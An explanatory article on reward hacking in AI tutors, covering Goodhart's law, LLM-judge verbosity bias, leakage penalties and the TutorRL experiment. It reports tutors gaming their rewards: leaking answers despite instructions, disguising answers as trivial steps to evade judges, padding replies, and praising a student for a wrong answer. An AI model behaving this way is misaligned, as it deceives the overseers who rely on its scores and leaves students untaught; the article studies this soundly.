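# Reward hacking in AI tutors: high scores for answers and explanations without student learning

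## What AI tutors are trained to do and what teaching is for

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps students learn a subject through conversation. Nearly all recent ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which produces text piece by piece. Schools now get them as standard software. Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, reported that Google is adding its tutoring feature to every Google Classroom. The feature asks students step-by-step questions instead of giving them final answers.

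Developers use scores to train, tune and choose these tutors. A score may measure whether an answer is right, whether a reader likes the explanation, or whether the student goes on to solve the problem. Each is a proxy for learning, which is harder to measure. Reward hacking occurs when a tutor raises its score in ways that do not help the student learn. For example, a tutor that gives away the answer can raise a student's success rate without teaching the student anything.

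Take a student who adds 1/3 and 1/4 and writes 2/7. The student has added the tops and the bottoms separately. A tutor could reply in at least three ways:

- A worked solution: "Use twelfths. 1/3 is 4/12 and 1/4 is 3/12, so the answer is 7/12."
- A lecture: "Great effort! Fractions trip up many learners, so let's explore them together. The denominator names the size of the pieces. Imagine one pizza cut into thirds and another cut into quarters: the slices don't match! We need a common denominator, and the smallest number that 3 and 4 both divide is 12. So 1/3 becomes 4/12, 1/4 becomes 3/12, and together they make 7/12. Does that make sense? You're doing brilliantly!"
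- A targeted question: "You started with 1/3, which is the same as 2/6, and added something to it. Is 2/7 bigger or smaller than 2/6?"

### How a language model becomes a tutor

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then trained further to act as a helpful assistant. Both stages favour worked solutions. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) notes that the pre-training text is full of questions followed directly by answers, and that the later training usually scores one reply at a time for immediate helpfulness. This scoring puts questions whose value appears several turns later at a disadvantage. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) adds that the people who produce the training examples are instructed to make replies as complete as possible in as few turns as possible. Such replies suit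 an office worker who needs a spreadsheet fixed, but they give the student who wrote 2/7 the correct answer, 7/12, straight away.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured how often general-purpose models give away the answer when tutoring. Each model tutored a simulated student, played by a second language model, on 500 mathematics problems, and a third model checked the dialogues for leaked answers. GPT-4o gave the solution away in 35% of dialogues and DeepSeek V3 in 47%. Within the Qwen family of open models, the version with 7 billion parameters leaked in 29% and the one with 72 billion in 61%, so greater ability did not prevent leakage. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates come from one simulated student and one checker. Macina and colleagues also count it as leakage when the tutor leaves the student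 only a trivial step, such as converting 1/3 and 1/4 to twelfths and then asking for 4/12 + 3/12.

Models also talk more than human tutors do. *TeachLM* compared models with recorded sessions from Polygence, a company that sells one-to-one project tutoring and employs two of the paper's three authors. The human tutors averaged 72 words a turn, and their students contributed about 30% of the words. Most of the models averaged 150 to 300 words a turn, and students contributed 5 to 15%. Part of the gap may come from comparing speech with typed chat.

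The easiest way to change such habits is prompting. The developer writes instructions that the model receives before the student's first message, for instance to ask one question at a time and hold back the answer. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode this way. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote the instructions with teachers and other specialists. It accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" so that it could revise the instructions quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

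Jurenka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, attribute the inconsistency to the limits of prompting. A prompt has to describe good tutoring in words, with all its exceptions, and it can only partly override what a model learned in earlier training. Their prompts worked for simple matters, such as fitting the vocabulary to a pupil's school year, but failed for most of the rest. Perczel and colleagues had similar trouble with a project tutor based on prompting GPT-4, which after months of revision still did not reliably vary its questions or avoid long blocks of text.

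Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on tutoring transcripts, which makes it more likely to respond as the teacher did. If the teachers tend to respond to an answer like 2/7 with a question, the model will too. Perczel and colleagues trained a tutor on Polygence's sessions, and in tests with simulated students it doubled the student's share of the talk and lengthened conversations by half. But Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that few good transcripts are public, and Macina and colleagues report that models trained this way lose some of their ability to solve problems. The model also learns to imitate the teacher's responses whether or not they helped the student.

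Developers can also train on preferences. Raters compare or grade replies, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their judgements as a number. If the examples show better and worse teaching, the result is a pedagogical reward model. In reinforcement learning, the tutor then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The number that training pushes a model to increase is called the reward. *LearnLM* (2024) reports that Google's team used this method to make Gemini follow teaching instructions and found it significantly more effective than supervised fine-tuning. The team had concluded that ideal tutoring is too hard to define once for every subject and culture, so its raters judged how closely a reply followed the instructions for that conversation, which leaves whoever writes the instructions to define good teaching.

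Reinforcement learning can also score a whole conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had their tutor hold eight complete dialogues with a simulated student about each problem, gave each dialogue a single reward at its end, and trained the tutor towards the dialogues that scored higher than the others. A question can therefore earn credit for a success ten turns later. The reward may be the simulated student's success rate, a judge's verdict or a mixture. Some designs add a reward gate, a condition that a dialogue must meet to earn any positive reward. Macina and colleagues use two gates, which require the tutor to state nothing false and not to hand over the solution.

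### Where scores exert pressure

Scores affect a model most directly during training, when every update moves it towards whatever raised the reward. They also matter when a team chooses between finished models, saved versions of one model, or prompts. The team runs each candidate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and keeps the one that scores highest. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate tutoring. It may use a rubric, a written list of criteria. This process can exploit flaws in the benchmark even if nobody intends it to. If a team tries thirty prompts and keeps the best, that prompt will tend to produce whatever the benchmark rewards, including things its designers didn't mean to reward.

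Perczel and colleagues used six measures, including words per turn and the number of questions a tutor asks at once, to compare tutors and to choose among saved versions of their own. They acknowledge that a tutor prompted with a few rules could score very well on all six, and that optimising for these measures alone would not guarantee good teaching. Google's LearnLM team relied on expert opinion instead. Educators played learners in 49 scripted scenarios, and other educators compared the resulting conversations, preferring LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average strength of 31%. These comparisons show how professionals judge the tutoring, but they could not measure learning because no real learners took part.

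After release, developers use ratings, return visits and time spent to guide changes to a tutor. OpenAI wrote that it chose prompting partly to learn quickly from student feedback, and that it was exploring ways to make study mode "more engaging". Students do not always want to be told the answer. Three adults whom Jurenka and colleagues interviewed during a programming course wanted short messages and small steps, and took pride in working things out for themselves. But they had chosen to learn Python, and a pupil with fractions homework due in the morning may well give a worked solution the higher rating.

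Jurenka and colleagues attribute this reliance on proxies to education's lack of both good data and a good measure of success, which successful fine-tuning needs. A program that plays Go can train on wins and losses, which are what its makers care about, but nobody has an equally clear and quick record of whether a child has understood fractions.

### Performance during help, and learning after it

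Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before language models existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what an observer can measure during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. The two can move in opposite directions. Practising one thing over and over usually improves performance in the session, while spreading the practice out usually produces better retention, and the conditions that cause the most errors in practice are often those that teach the most. Learners tend to take a smooth session as proof of learning and can come to prefer the poorer method, so a student's rating at the end of a session is weak evidence of how well the tutor taught.

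Copying 7/12 from a worked solution on the screen is performance. Learning would show if the student could solve 2/5 + 1/4 a week later with the tutor switched off. That would be an unaided test, meaning one taken without the tutor or anything it has said. 2/5 + 1/4 is a near-transfer problem because it uses the same method with new numbers. The learning gain is the improvement from a test before tutoring to a test after it, and it means little if the student can consult the tutor during the second test.

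Much early research on AI in education did not distinguish performance from learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine student learning but reported a large gain in academic performance, of 0.7 standard deviations. They think the gain probably reflects success on the immediate task. As the blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026) recounts, the meta-analysis itself acknowledged that, of the 51 studies behind its performance estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. The estimate may therefore reflect a good deal of ChatGPT's own work.

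In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested everyone unaided, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores on both tests, but the gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. OECD (2026) summarises other trials in which students did better work with a general chatbot, then lost the advantage or fell behind in exams without it.

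Teachers have long had to decide how much help to give. Researchers who worked with rule-based tutoring software named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but if the tutor helps too much, it does the work and the student learns nothing. The right amount depends on the student. The question about 2/7 and 2/6 is good help for a student who can compare two fractions with the same top number. A student who can't do that needs more help, perhaps a drawing of two bars, one cut into sevenths and the other into sixths. It may be sensible to start a complete beginner with a full worked example.

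Teachers handle the dilemma by scaffolding: they give graduated help that leaves the reasoning to the student, and withdraw it as the student improves. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared four benchmarks for AI tutors and found the same signs of scaffolding in all of them: the tutor withholds the answer, addresses the student's particular mistake, asks guiding questions, gives minimal hints and stays on topic. The list doesn't include withdrawing help, although that is part of the definition of scaffolding. A benchmark based on single replies or short chats is unlikely to capture it.

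### How the three replies would score

A correctness check for the answer 7/12 passes the worked solution and the lecture but fails the question, which contains no answer. A check for false statements passes all three, so neither check scores the question higher than the other two responses.

An LLM judge's rating depends on its instructions. A judge asked only how clear and helpful each reply is could easily rank the lecture first. If it does so because the lecture is longer, not because it is better, the judge has a verbosity bias. A rubric may not help. Suppose it lists encouragement, an everyday comparison and a check for understanding. The lecture has all three, though its check is "Does that make sense?", to which the student can say yes without thinking. Raising a score this way, through layout, keywords or stock tutoring phrases, is format gaming. It does not fool every reader. The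 LearnLM team saw no clear overall relationship between the length of replies and their quality as perceived by its human experts. A rubric with a heavy penalty for leakage, however, would favour the question.

The question is most likely to help the student solve 2/5 + 1/4 unaided a week later, because it confronts them with the fact that 2/7 is less than the 1/3 they started with. The student still has to arrive at common denominators in the turns that follow. Some students would do just as well by studying the worked solution closely. These predictions are based on research on learning, and results in a real class could differ.

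### Reward hacking, mistakes and cheating

Suppose a developer trains a tutor on the judge's ratings, and over many updates the tutor shifts from asking questions to lecturing. Its ratings rise, but students' scores on unaided tests stay flat. This is reward hacking, and the tutor doesn't have to intend it, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Formal accounts describe this as pursuing a proxy past the point where it tracks the goal.

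Reward hacking differs from ordinary error. A tutor that tells a student 1/3 + 1/4 is 5/12 will score lower on a sound correctness check. Reward hacking raises the score, so the fault is hard to notice from the scores alone. A tutor can also make an error and be rewarded for it, for example if it has learned to call a student's answer of 2/7 correct because students give higher ratings to praise.

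A student who cheats is exploiting the tutor, which is a separate problem from reward hacking. Neagu and colleagues distinguish students who ask for just enough help to carry on from those who ask for the answer outright. They also note that users of older tutoring software would "game the system" by clicking through hints or guessing systematically until the answer appeared. A tutor that gives in when a student demands the answer 7/12 may only be following its instructions badly. But if it gives in because training rewarded it for satisfying students, then the tutor is also reward hacking, and both problems occur in the same conversation.

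## How a score for answer quality can rise while learning does not

A tutor's scores and its students' learning can improve together for a while. If a model gets 1/3 + 1/4 wrong, training that corrects its arithmetic can improve both. The theory of reward hacking deals with the next stage, when some of the remaining ways to raise the score don't help the student learn.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare policies. A policy is a rule for acting, and for a tutor it is the probability of each possible reply given the conversation so far. The value of a policy, written J, is the total reward it earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

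J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) but J_true(B) < J_true(A).

Switching from A to B then raises the score but lowers the true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a switch that raises the score can never lower the true value. The definition leaves out the milder case in which the score rises and learning stays flat, which is also reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

Leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that chooses which rooms to clean in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms earns more than another while cleaning fewer rooms. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

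Even the safe kind of omission becomes unsafe once a tutor can choose its responses at random, as language models do when they generate replies. Suppose the student who wrote 2/7 has a 60% chance of later solving 2/5 + 1/4 unaided after a targeted question, 40% after a hint and 30% after a worked solution. A proxy gives 1 point for a question and 0 for anything else. Among tutors that always respond in the same way, this proxy never ranks a worse tutor above a better one. But a tutor that asks a question 10% of the time and gives the solution the other 90% scores 0.1 on average, while one that always hints scores 0. The student's chance of success is only 33% with the higher-scoring tutor, compared with 40% with the one that always hints.

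Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. On any set of policies with room to vary slightly in every direction, if a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant, they must rank all the policies identically. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. If two reward functions give the actions different relative rewards, some shift in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that already score well doesn't help, because that set still has room for the shift. The theorem shows how much a perfectly safe proxy would have to capture, but it isn't a proof about any particular tutor, since a network with 7 billion parameters can't produce every possible policy.

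When a team chooses among a finite set of policies, such as thirty fixed prompts, the original theorem guarantees that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies must not all lie on one line. Thirty settings of a single parameter for how often the tutor gives away the solution would violate it. Any reward would then either rise or fall steadily as the parameter increased, so two rewards that ranked one pair of settings differently would rank every pair differently. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee has little practical use. The blog post *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that the safe proxy is made by altering the true reward very slightly, and a team that knew the true reward would hardly need a proxy.

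Skalse and colleagues also caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". An excellent lesson with a low score is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never have come across that lesson. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. For a tutor, the natural reference is the model before training, so the test is whether students would have learned more from that model. *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) proposes a severity index for tutoring instead of a yes-or-no definition.

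### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it affects any inexact measure. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the prompt with the highest score is probably both good and lucky. A team that tests thirty prompts and keeps the top scorer should expect it to do less well with students than its score suggests, though still better than a prompt picked at random.

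In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held over the observed range fails outside it. Suppose raters compare explanations of 20 to 120 words and prefer the longer ones because those give the reason for using twelfths. A reward model may learn that longer is better and then give its highest score to a 600-word lecture unlike anything the raters saw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments, they had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

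Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes a measure without changing what made it correlate with the goal. Students who write more in a tutoring chat may learn more, because interest in the subject leads to both. A tutor that gets them to write more by asking about their weekend raises the word count but not their interest in the subject. Manheim and Garrabrant give the more direct example of a teacher who alters grades. A tutor raises the solve rate in much the same way when it shows the answer, 7/12, just before a check in which the student can still read the chat.

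Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. If a school district buys whichever tutor tops a published benchmark, a vendor can tune its product to the benchmark's rubric. The tutor could also be the second party if it worked out how its judge scores answers and acted on that. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but warned that later models might not be. The other three mechanisms can occur without any strategy by the tutor.

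### The penalty at which telling stops paying

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor with a reward that combines success and a penalty:

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0).

The solve rate is the share of the simulated student's post-dialogue attempts that reach the right answer. The developer sets λ, the size of the penalty.

Take two kinds of dialogue, with invented figures. In "telling", the tutor gives the solution, and the student then succeeds 95% of the time. In "teaching", the tutor leaves the reasoning to the student, who succeeds 60% of the time. The judge flags 80% of telling dialogues and wrongly flags 10% of teaching ones. The average rewards are

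telling: 0.95 − 0.80λ

teaching: 0.60 − 0.10λ.

Telling therefore pays as long as

λ < (0.95 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5.

When λ is 0.3, telling earns a reward of 0.71 and teaching earns 0.57, so training favours telling. At 0.5 both earn 0.55, so training has no steady push either way. At 1 telling earns 0.15 and teaching earns 0.50, so training favours teaching. In the training runs of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, adding a penalty cut leakage sharply.

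A weaker judge raises the threshold. λ must exceed 0.875 if the judge catches only 50% of telling dialogues and still wrongly flags 10% of teaching ones, and 3.5 if it catches 40% and wrongly flags 30%. If it flags both kinds equally often, no λ is large enough, because the penalty lowers both average scores by the same amount and telling keeps its lead of 0.35.

The bottom of the fraction, 0.80 − 0.10, measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of dialogue and is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which a fallible checker's pass or fail is the only reward. In their model, wrong answers die out when the index is above zero, drift when it is zero and take over when it is below. Above zero, the checker's errors mostly just slow learning down. Experiments on Python problems with deliberately added checker errors showed the same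 boundary. A tutor's judge needs to be better than that because the solve rate favours telling, so λ times the index has to exceed 0.35, not just zero. The same analysis implies that a tutor that always tells can't improve this way at any penalty, because training has no teaching dialogues to reinforce.

An average can also hide weak spots. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on programming tasks whose automatic tests wrongly passed some bad code. Training did not increase the overall share of wrongly rewarded code, but close to half of the reward given in error went to code with real bugs, concentrated on predictable tasks. A tutor's judge could have the same flaw. Suppose that on four-fifths of the problems it catches 95% of the cases where the tutor gives away the answer, and on the rest it catches 20%, for an average of 80%. With a false-flag rate of 10%, the penalty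 needed to deter giving away the answer is about 0.41 on most problems and 3.5 on the remaining fifth. A penalty of 1 would teach the tutor to hold back the answer on most problems and give it away on the others.

The threshold also rises with difficulty. If a problem is so hard that teaching succeeds only 20% of the time, telling leads by 0.75 and the threshold rises to about 1.07, even with the original judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained on problems that the student model could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time, so one penalty had to cover a wide range of difficulty.

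A real tutor also has more than two options. It can disguise telling by leaving the student only the trivial step of 4/12 + 3/12. Suppose this gives a solve rate of 90% and the judge flags it only 20% of the time. Or the tutor can offer nothing except "What do you think comes next?", with a solve rate of 20% and no flags. The average rewards are then:

| Tutor's behaviour | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3.5 | λ = 5 |
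|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open telling | 0.95 | 0.15 | −1.85 | −3.05 |
| Disguised telling | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Teaching | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Empty questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Teaching earns the most only when the penalty λ is between 3 and 4. If λ is lower, the tutor does best by telling, either openly or in disguise, and if it is higher, by refusing to help. A developer who saw open telling disappear at λ = 1 might think the problem was solved, even though disguised telling would remain.

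Improving the judge widens that range. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues took four verdicts on each dialogue, two about leakage and two about helpfulness, and applied the penalty if any was negative. The helpfulness verdicts could catch empty questions. Repeated verdicts can also make up for a judge that often misses telling. If each of four independent verdicts flags 50% of telling dialogues and 5% of teaching ones, at least one verdict flags about 94% of telling dialogues and 19% of teaching ones, and the threshold for open telling falls from 0.78 to 0.47. The real benefit would be smaller because verdicts from the same model tend to miss the same cases.

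An even stronger version of their reward uses a gate, which gives a rejected dialogue −λ whatever its solve rate. Open telling then keeps its 0.95 only in the 20% of cases that the judge misses, so even at λ = 0 it averages 0.19, compared with 0.54 for teaching. This assumes that rejected dialogues have the same solve rate as others of their kind. Disguised telling would still score higher than teaching until λ reached 1.8.

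### What the best of 16 replies is best at

Verbosity bias needs no training to do its work. Suppose a tutor writes 16 candidate replies, a judge scores them, and the student sees the winner. Let

score = quality + length effect,

where the two parts are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Both are measured from the average reply. Variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

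The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for computing such values. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning reply scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. Quality and the length effect contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of that advantage, and the winning reply is only 1.25 above average in quality. Choosing by quality alone would have produced a reply 1.77 above average in quality. If replies average 100 words with a standard deviation of 40, and the length effect is proportional to the word count, the winner will average 150 words.

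Gao and colleagues give the general rule that quality's share of the gain is its variance divided by the total variance. If the length effect has twice the standard deviation of quality, that share is one-fifth. With this more biased judge, the winning score rises to about 3.95 above average, while the gain in quality shrinks to 0.79.

Adding more candidates strengthens selection. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) puts the highest of 1,000 draws at about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With equal variances again, the score gain becomes 4.59 and the quality gain 2.29. The gap between them has nearly doubled, but quality is still rising. In this model the length bias reduces the quality gain from selection but never makes the chosen reply worse than average, so it can't by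 itself explain a score that rises while learning does not.

Learning can stall or fall while the score rises if extra length tires or distracts the student. Suppose learning equals quality minus k times the length effect. Choosing the best of 16 answers then improves learning by 1.25 × (1 − k). At k = 1, the score rises by 2.50 and learning doesn't change; at higher values of k, learning falls. If the harm instead grows with the square of the extra length, mild selection improves learning but strong selection reduces it.

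El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart effects, where pushing the measure too far is useless, from strong ones, where it is harmful, and prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in the score are. Such errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but common enough under a heavy-tailed one to dominate the top scores, as might happen if a judge's bonus for length had no ceiling. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed error can let scores climb without limit while true quality stays close to where it started. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger selection can keep improving quality.

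Gao and colleagues observed a rise and fall in practice. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller ones learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then selected or trained replies to please the small models and checked them with the large one. Its score went up at first and later came down, while the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-n selection the large model's score fitted

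R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the model's usual output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger imitators and more training data gave better results. But the large model was a stand-in for people's preferences, and a tutor could please it perfectly without anyone learning fractions.

Reinforcement learning can go further than picking from 16 candidates. Each update builds on the last, so the tutor can end up writing replies that the original tutor would almost never have written. The approximation for 16 normal draws gives little information about such replies.

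### What experiments have to supply

Neither calculation measures learning. The 0.95 and 0.60 are success rates with the dialogue still in view, so they determine only which behaviour earns more reward. The threshold also does not show that telling is bad for the student. If a complete beginner needs a worked solution, a penalty above 0.5 would discourage the tutor from giving the better lesson. Finding out which kind of tutoring produces more learning requires randomly assigning students to each kind and then testing them without help.

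The judge's error rates depend on what the tutor does, so people have to label new dialogues throughout training to remeasure those rates. A judge that catches 80% of leaks before training may catch far fewer once the tutor has learned to disguise them.

To test whether a judge rewards length, evaluators can have it score short and long versions of the same explanation. Asking a second judge to rescore the winning replies is less informative. If the excess came from random error in the original scores, it will mostly disappear, but a second judge that also favors long replies will reproduce the full 2.50. Neither check measures k, which is how much length harms the student's learning. To estimate k, researchers would have to give students the short and long versions and test the students later on 2/5 + 1/4.

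## Training a tutor on whether the student solves the problem

The most direct way to reward a tutor is to check whether the student can solve the problem after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, trained one model several times with this reward, varying the penalty for giving the solution away to see what the reward does on its own and how much a penalty helps. They released one tutor from the project as TutorRL-7B, and the method is often called TutorRL. The model's Hugging Face page, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, lists interactive mathematics tutoring among its intended uses. In their paper, the researchers call for safeguards and user testing before anyone gives the model to real students.

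### One round of training

The experiment uses three language models. The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about the same size and stays fixed during training. The judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The 10,000 training problems come from the BigMath collection, and each has a single numerical answer. Working alone, the student gets about 25% of the problems right and the untrained tutor gets 66%. The tutor receives the problem but no answer key, so it can only give away solutions it can work out itself.

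Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws 16 problems. For each one it decides at random whether the student opens with an attempted solution or the tutor opens the conversation.
2. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations about each problem, with at most 16 turns in each. The tutor's instructions forbid it to reveal the answer at any point.
3. The student writes eight new solutions to the same problem, with the conversation still in view. The program checks each final answer.
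4. The judge assesses the conversation four times, twice with a prompt about leakage and twice with a prompt about helpfulness.
5. The program turns these results into a reward, and the update moves the tutor towards the conversations that scored above the average of the eight.

As in the previous section's formula, the reward is the share of the eight solutions that are correct, minus λ if any of the four verdicts is a rejection.

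Suppose the student gets six of the eight solutions right. If the judge accepts the conversation all four times, the reward is 0.75. If the judge rejects it once and λ is 0.75, the reward is 0, the same as for an accepted conversation after which the student gets no solutions right.

Only reward differences within a group of eight conversations affect the update, so the penalty cancels out if the judge rejects all eight. The update then favours whichever conversation produced the most right answers, which could well be the one that told the student the most. The stricter variant avoids this by giving every rejected conversation a flat reward of −λ. Eight rejections then earn identical rewards, and the tutor learns nothing from them.

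The full reward also adds 0.1 if the tutor ends the conversation itself and subtracts 0.5 if any of its turns exceeds the length limit. The bonus for ending the conversation is nearly as large as the reward for one more right answer out of eight. A training run took about 300 updates and cost roughly $400, so the team could afford to repeat it with different penalties.

### What the penalty changed

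Each trained tutor then taught the same simulated student on 500 new problems. The table shows how much the student's solve rate rose after the conversation, and how often a different judge, Gemma3-27B, found that the tutor had leaked the solution. The last column shows the average score of the tutor's replies from a pedagogical reward model not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leak | Pedagogical reward model |
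|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

The run without a penalty is a clear case of reward hacking. Training on the student's success alone tripled the leak rate, even though the tutor's instructions still prohibited revealing the answer. The student's solve rate rose to around 60%, not far below the 66% that the untrained tutor solved on its own. This is roughly what would be expected if the student were mostly copying the tutor's solutions, including the wrong ones.

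A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and lowered the solve rate by only about 5 points, as expected from the threshold argument in the previous section. Higher penalties reduced leakage further, but not steadily. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 leaked more often than the one trained at 0.75 and helped the student slightly less, while the one at 1.25 did better than the one at 1.0 on both measures. With 500 conversations per tutor, sampling error would typically change the gap between two such leak rates by about 2 points. The gap between 0.75 and 1.0 is nearly 8 points, so differences between training runs are a more likely cause. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable, and they report one result for each λ. Because λ alone does not determine the leak rate, a developer who wants a particular rate would have to train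 several tutors and measure them.

The team presents λ as a control over a trade-off between student success and good teaching. The student's gain falls by 15 points as λ rises from 0 to 1.5, but it's unclear how many of those points represented understanding, because a student who can reread the conversation can score them by copying.

The same doubt applies to LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model. It almost never leaked and had the highest score from the pedagogical reward model, yet it raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training may penalise leaking too heavily, so it withholds direct guidance when a student needs it. That is plausible, but a tutor that gives the student nothing to copy will do badly on this test even if it teaches well. LearnLM also hadn't been trained with this student, whereas the TutorRL models had.

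Results from the stricter variant of the reward give some idea of how much withholding answers reduces the gain in solve rate. With this variant at λ = 1.0, the tutor leaked answers in 5.3% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 12.6 points. When it could also write private notes before each reply, it leaked in 6.9% and raised the solve rate by 20.5 points. A tutor trained only on the judge's approval, with no credit for right answers, leaked in 3.4% and still raised the solve rate by 7.6 points.

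### Leaving the student "2 + 3 = ?"

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that models trained with a low penalty often stated solutions outright or left the student only a fragment of the work, such as "2 + 3 = ?", which is the disguised telling described in the previous section.

For 1/3 + 1/4, such a tutor might ask whether the student agrees that 1/3 equals 4/12, then whether they agree that 1/4 equals 3/12, and finally what 4/12 + 3/12 is. The student writes 7/12, and so is the first to state the answer. But the tutor chose the common denominator and converted both fractions, while the student only said yes twice and added 4 and 3. When the student tries the same problem again, they can reuse every step.

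The wording of the leakage prompt allows this. Under it, the judge should reject a tutor that gives the full answer at the outset, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the whole solution without engaging the student meaningfully. A tutor can avoid the first two faults by spreading the steps over three messages and ending each with a question. Whether it commits the third depends on what the judge considers meaningful engagement. Macina and colleagues later used a stricter prompt, under which a tutor also fails if it leaves the student only arithmetic. By that standard, the released TutorRL-7B gave away the solution in 83% of conversations.

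A transcript can look like good tutoring even when the tutor teaches a wrong answer, as in one that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number they entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained at λ = 0.75, gets the student to work out that 9² is 81 and then says that 81 is the correct answer. It adds that it is not giving the answer away and asks the student what the answer should have been. When the student repeats 81, the tutor congratulates them on working it out alone.

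The tutor has stated a wrong answer, had the student repeat it, and praised the student's independence. The solve rate offers some protection against this, because the tutor gets no reward if the student keeps answering 81. The judge offers less, because its prompts don't include the correct answer. This is only one conversation, but the researchers chose it to illustrate guidance without telling, and its questions and encouragement evidently made it look like that.

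### How far the defences reach

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues expected the tutor to find weaknesses in its judge, so they required all four verdicts to be favourable. Their formula also allows for several judge models, so that the tutor can't adapt to the quirks of one. In the experiment, however, all four verdicts came from the same Qwen model and probably shared its weaknesses.

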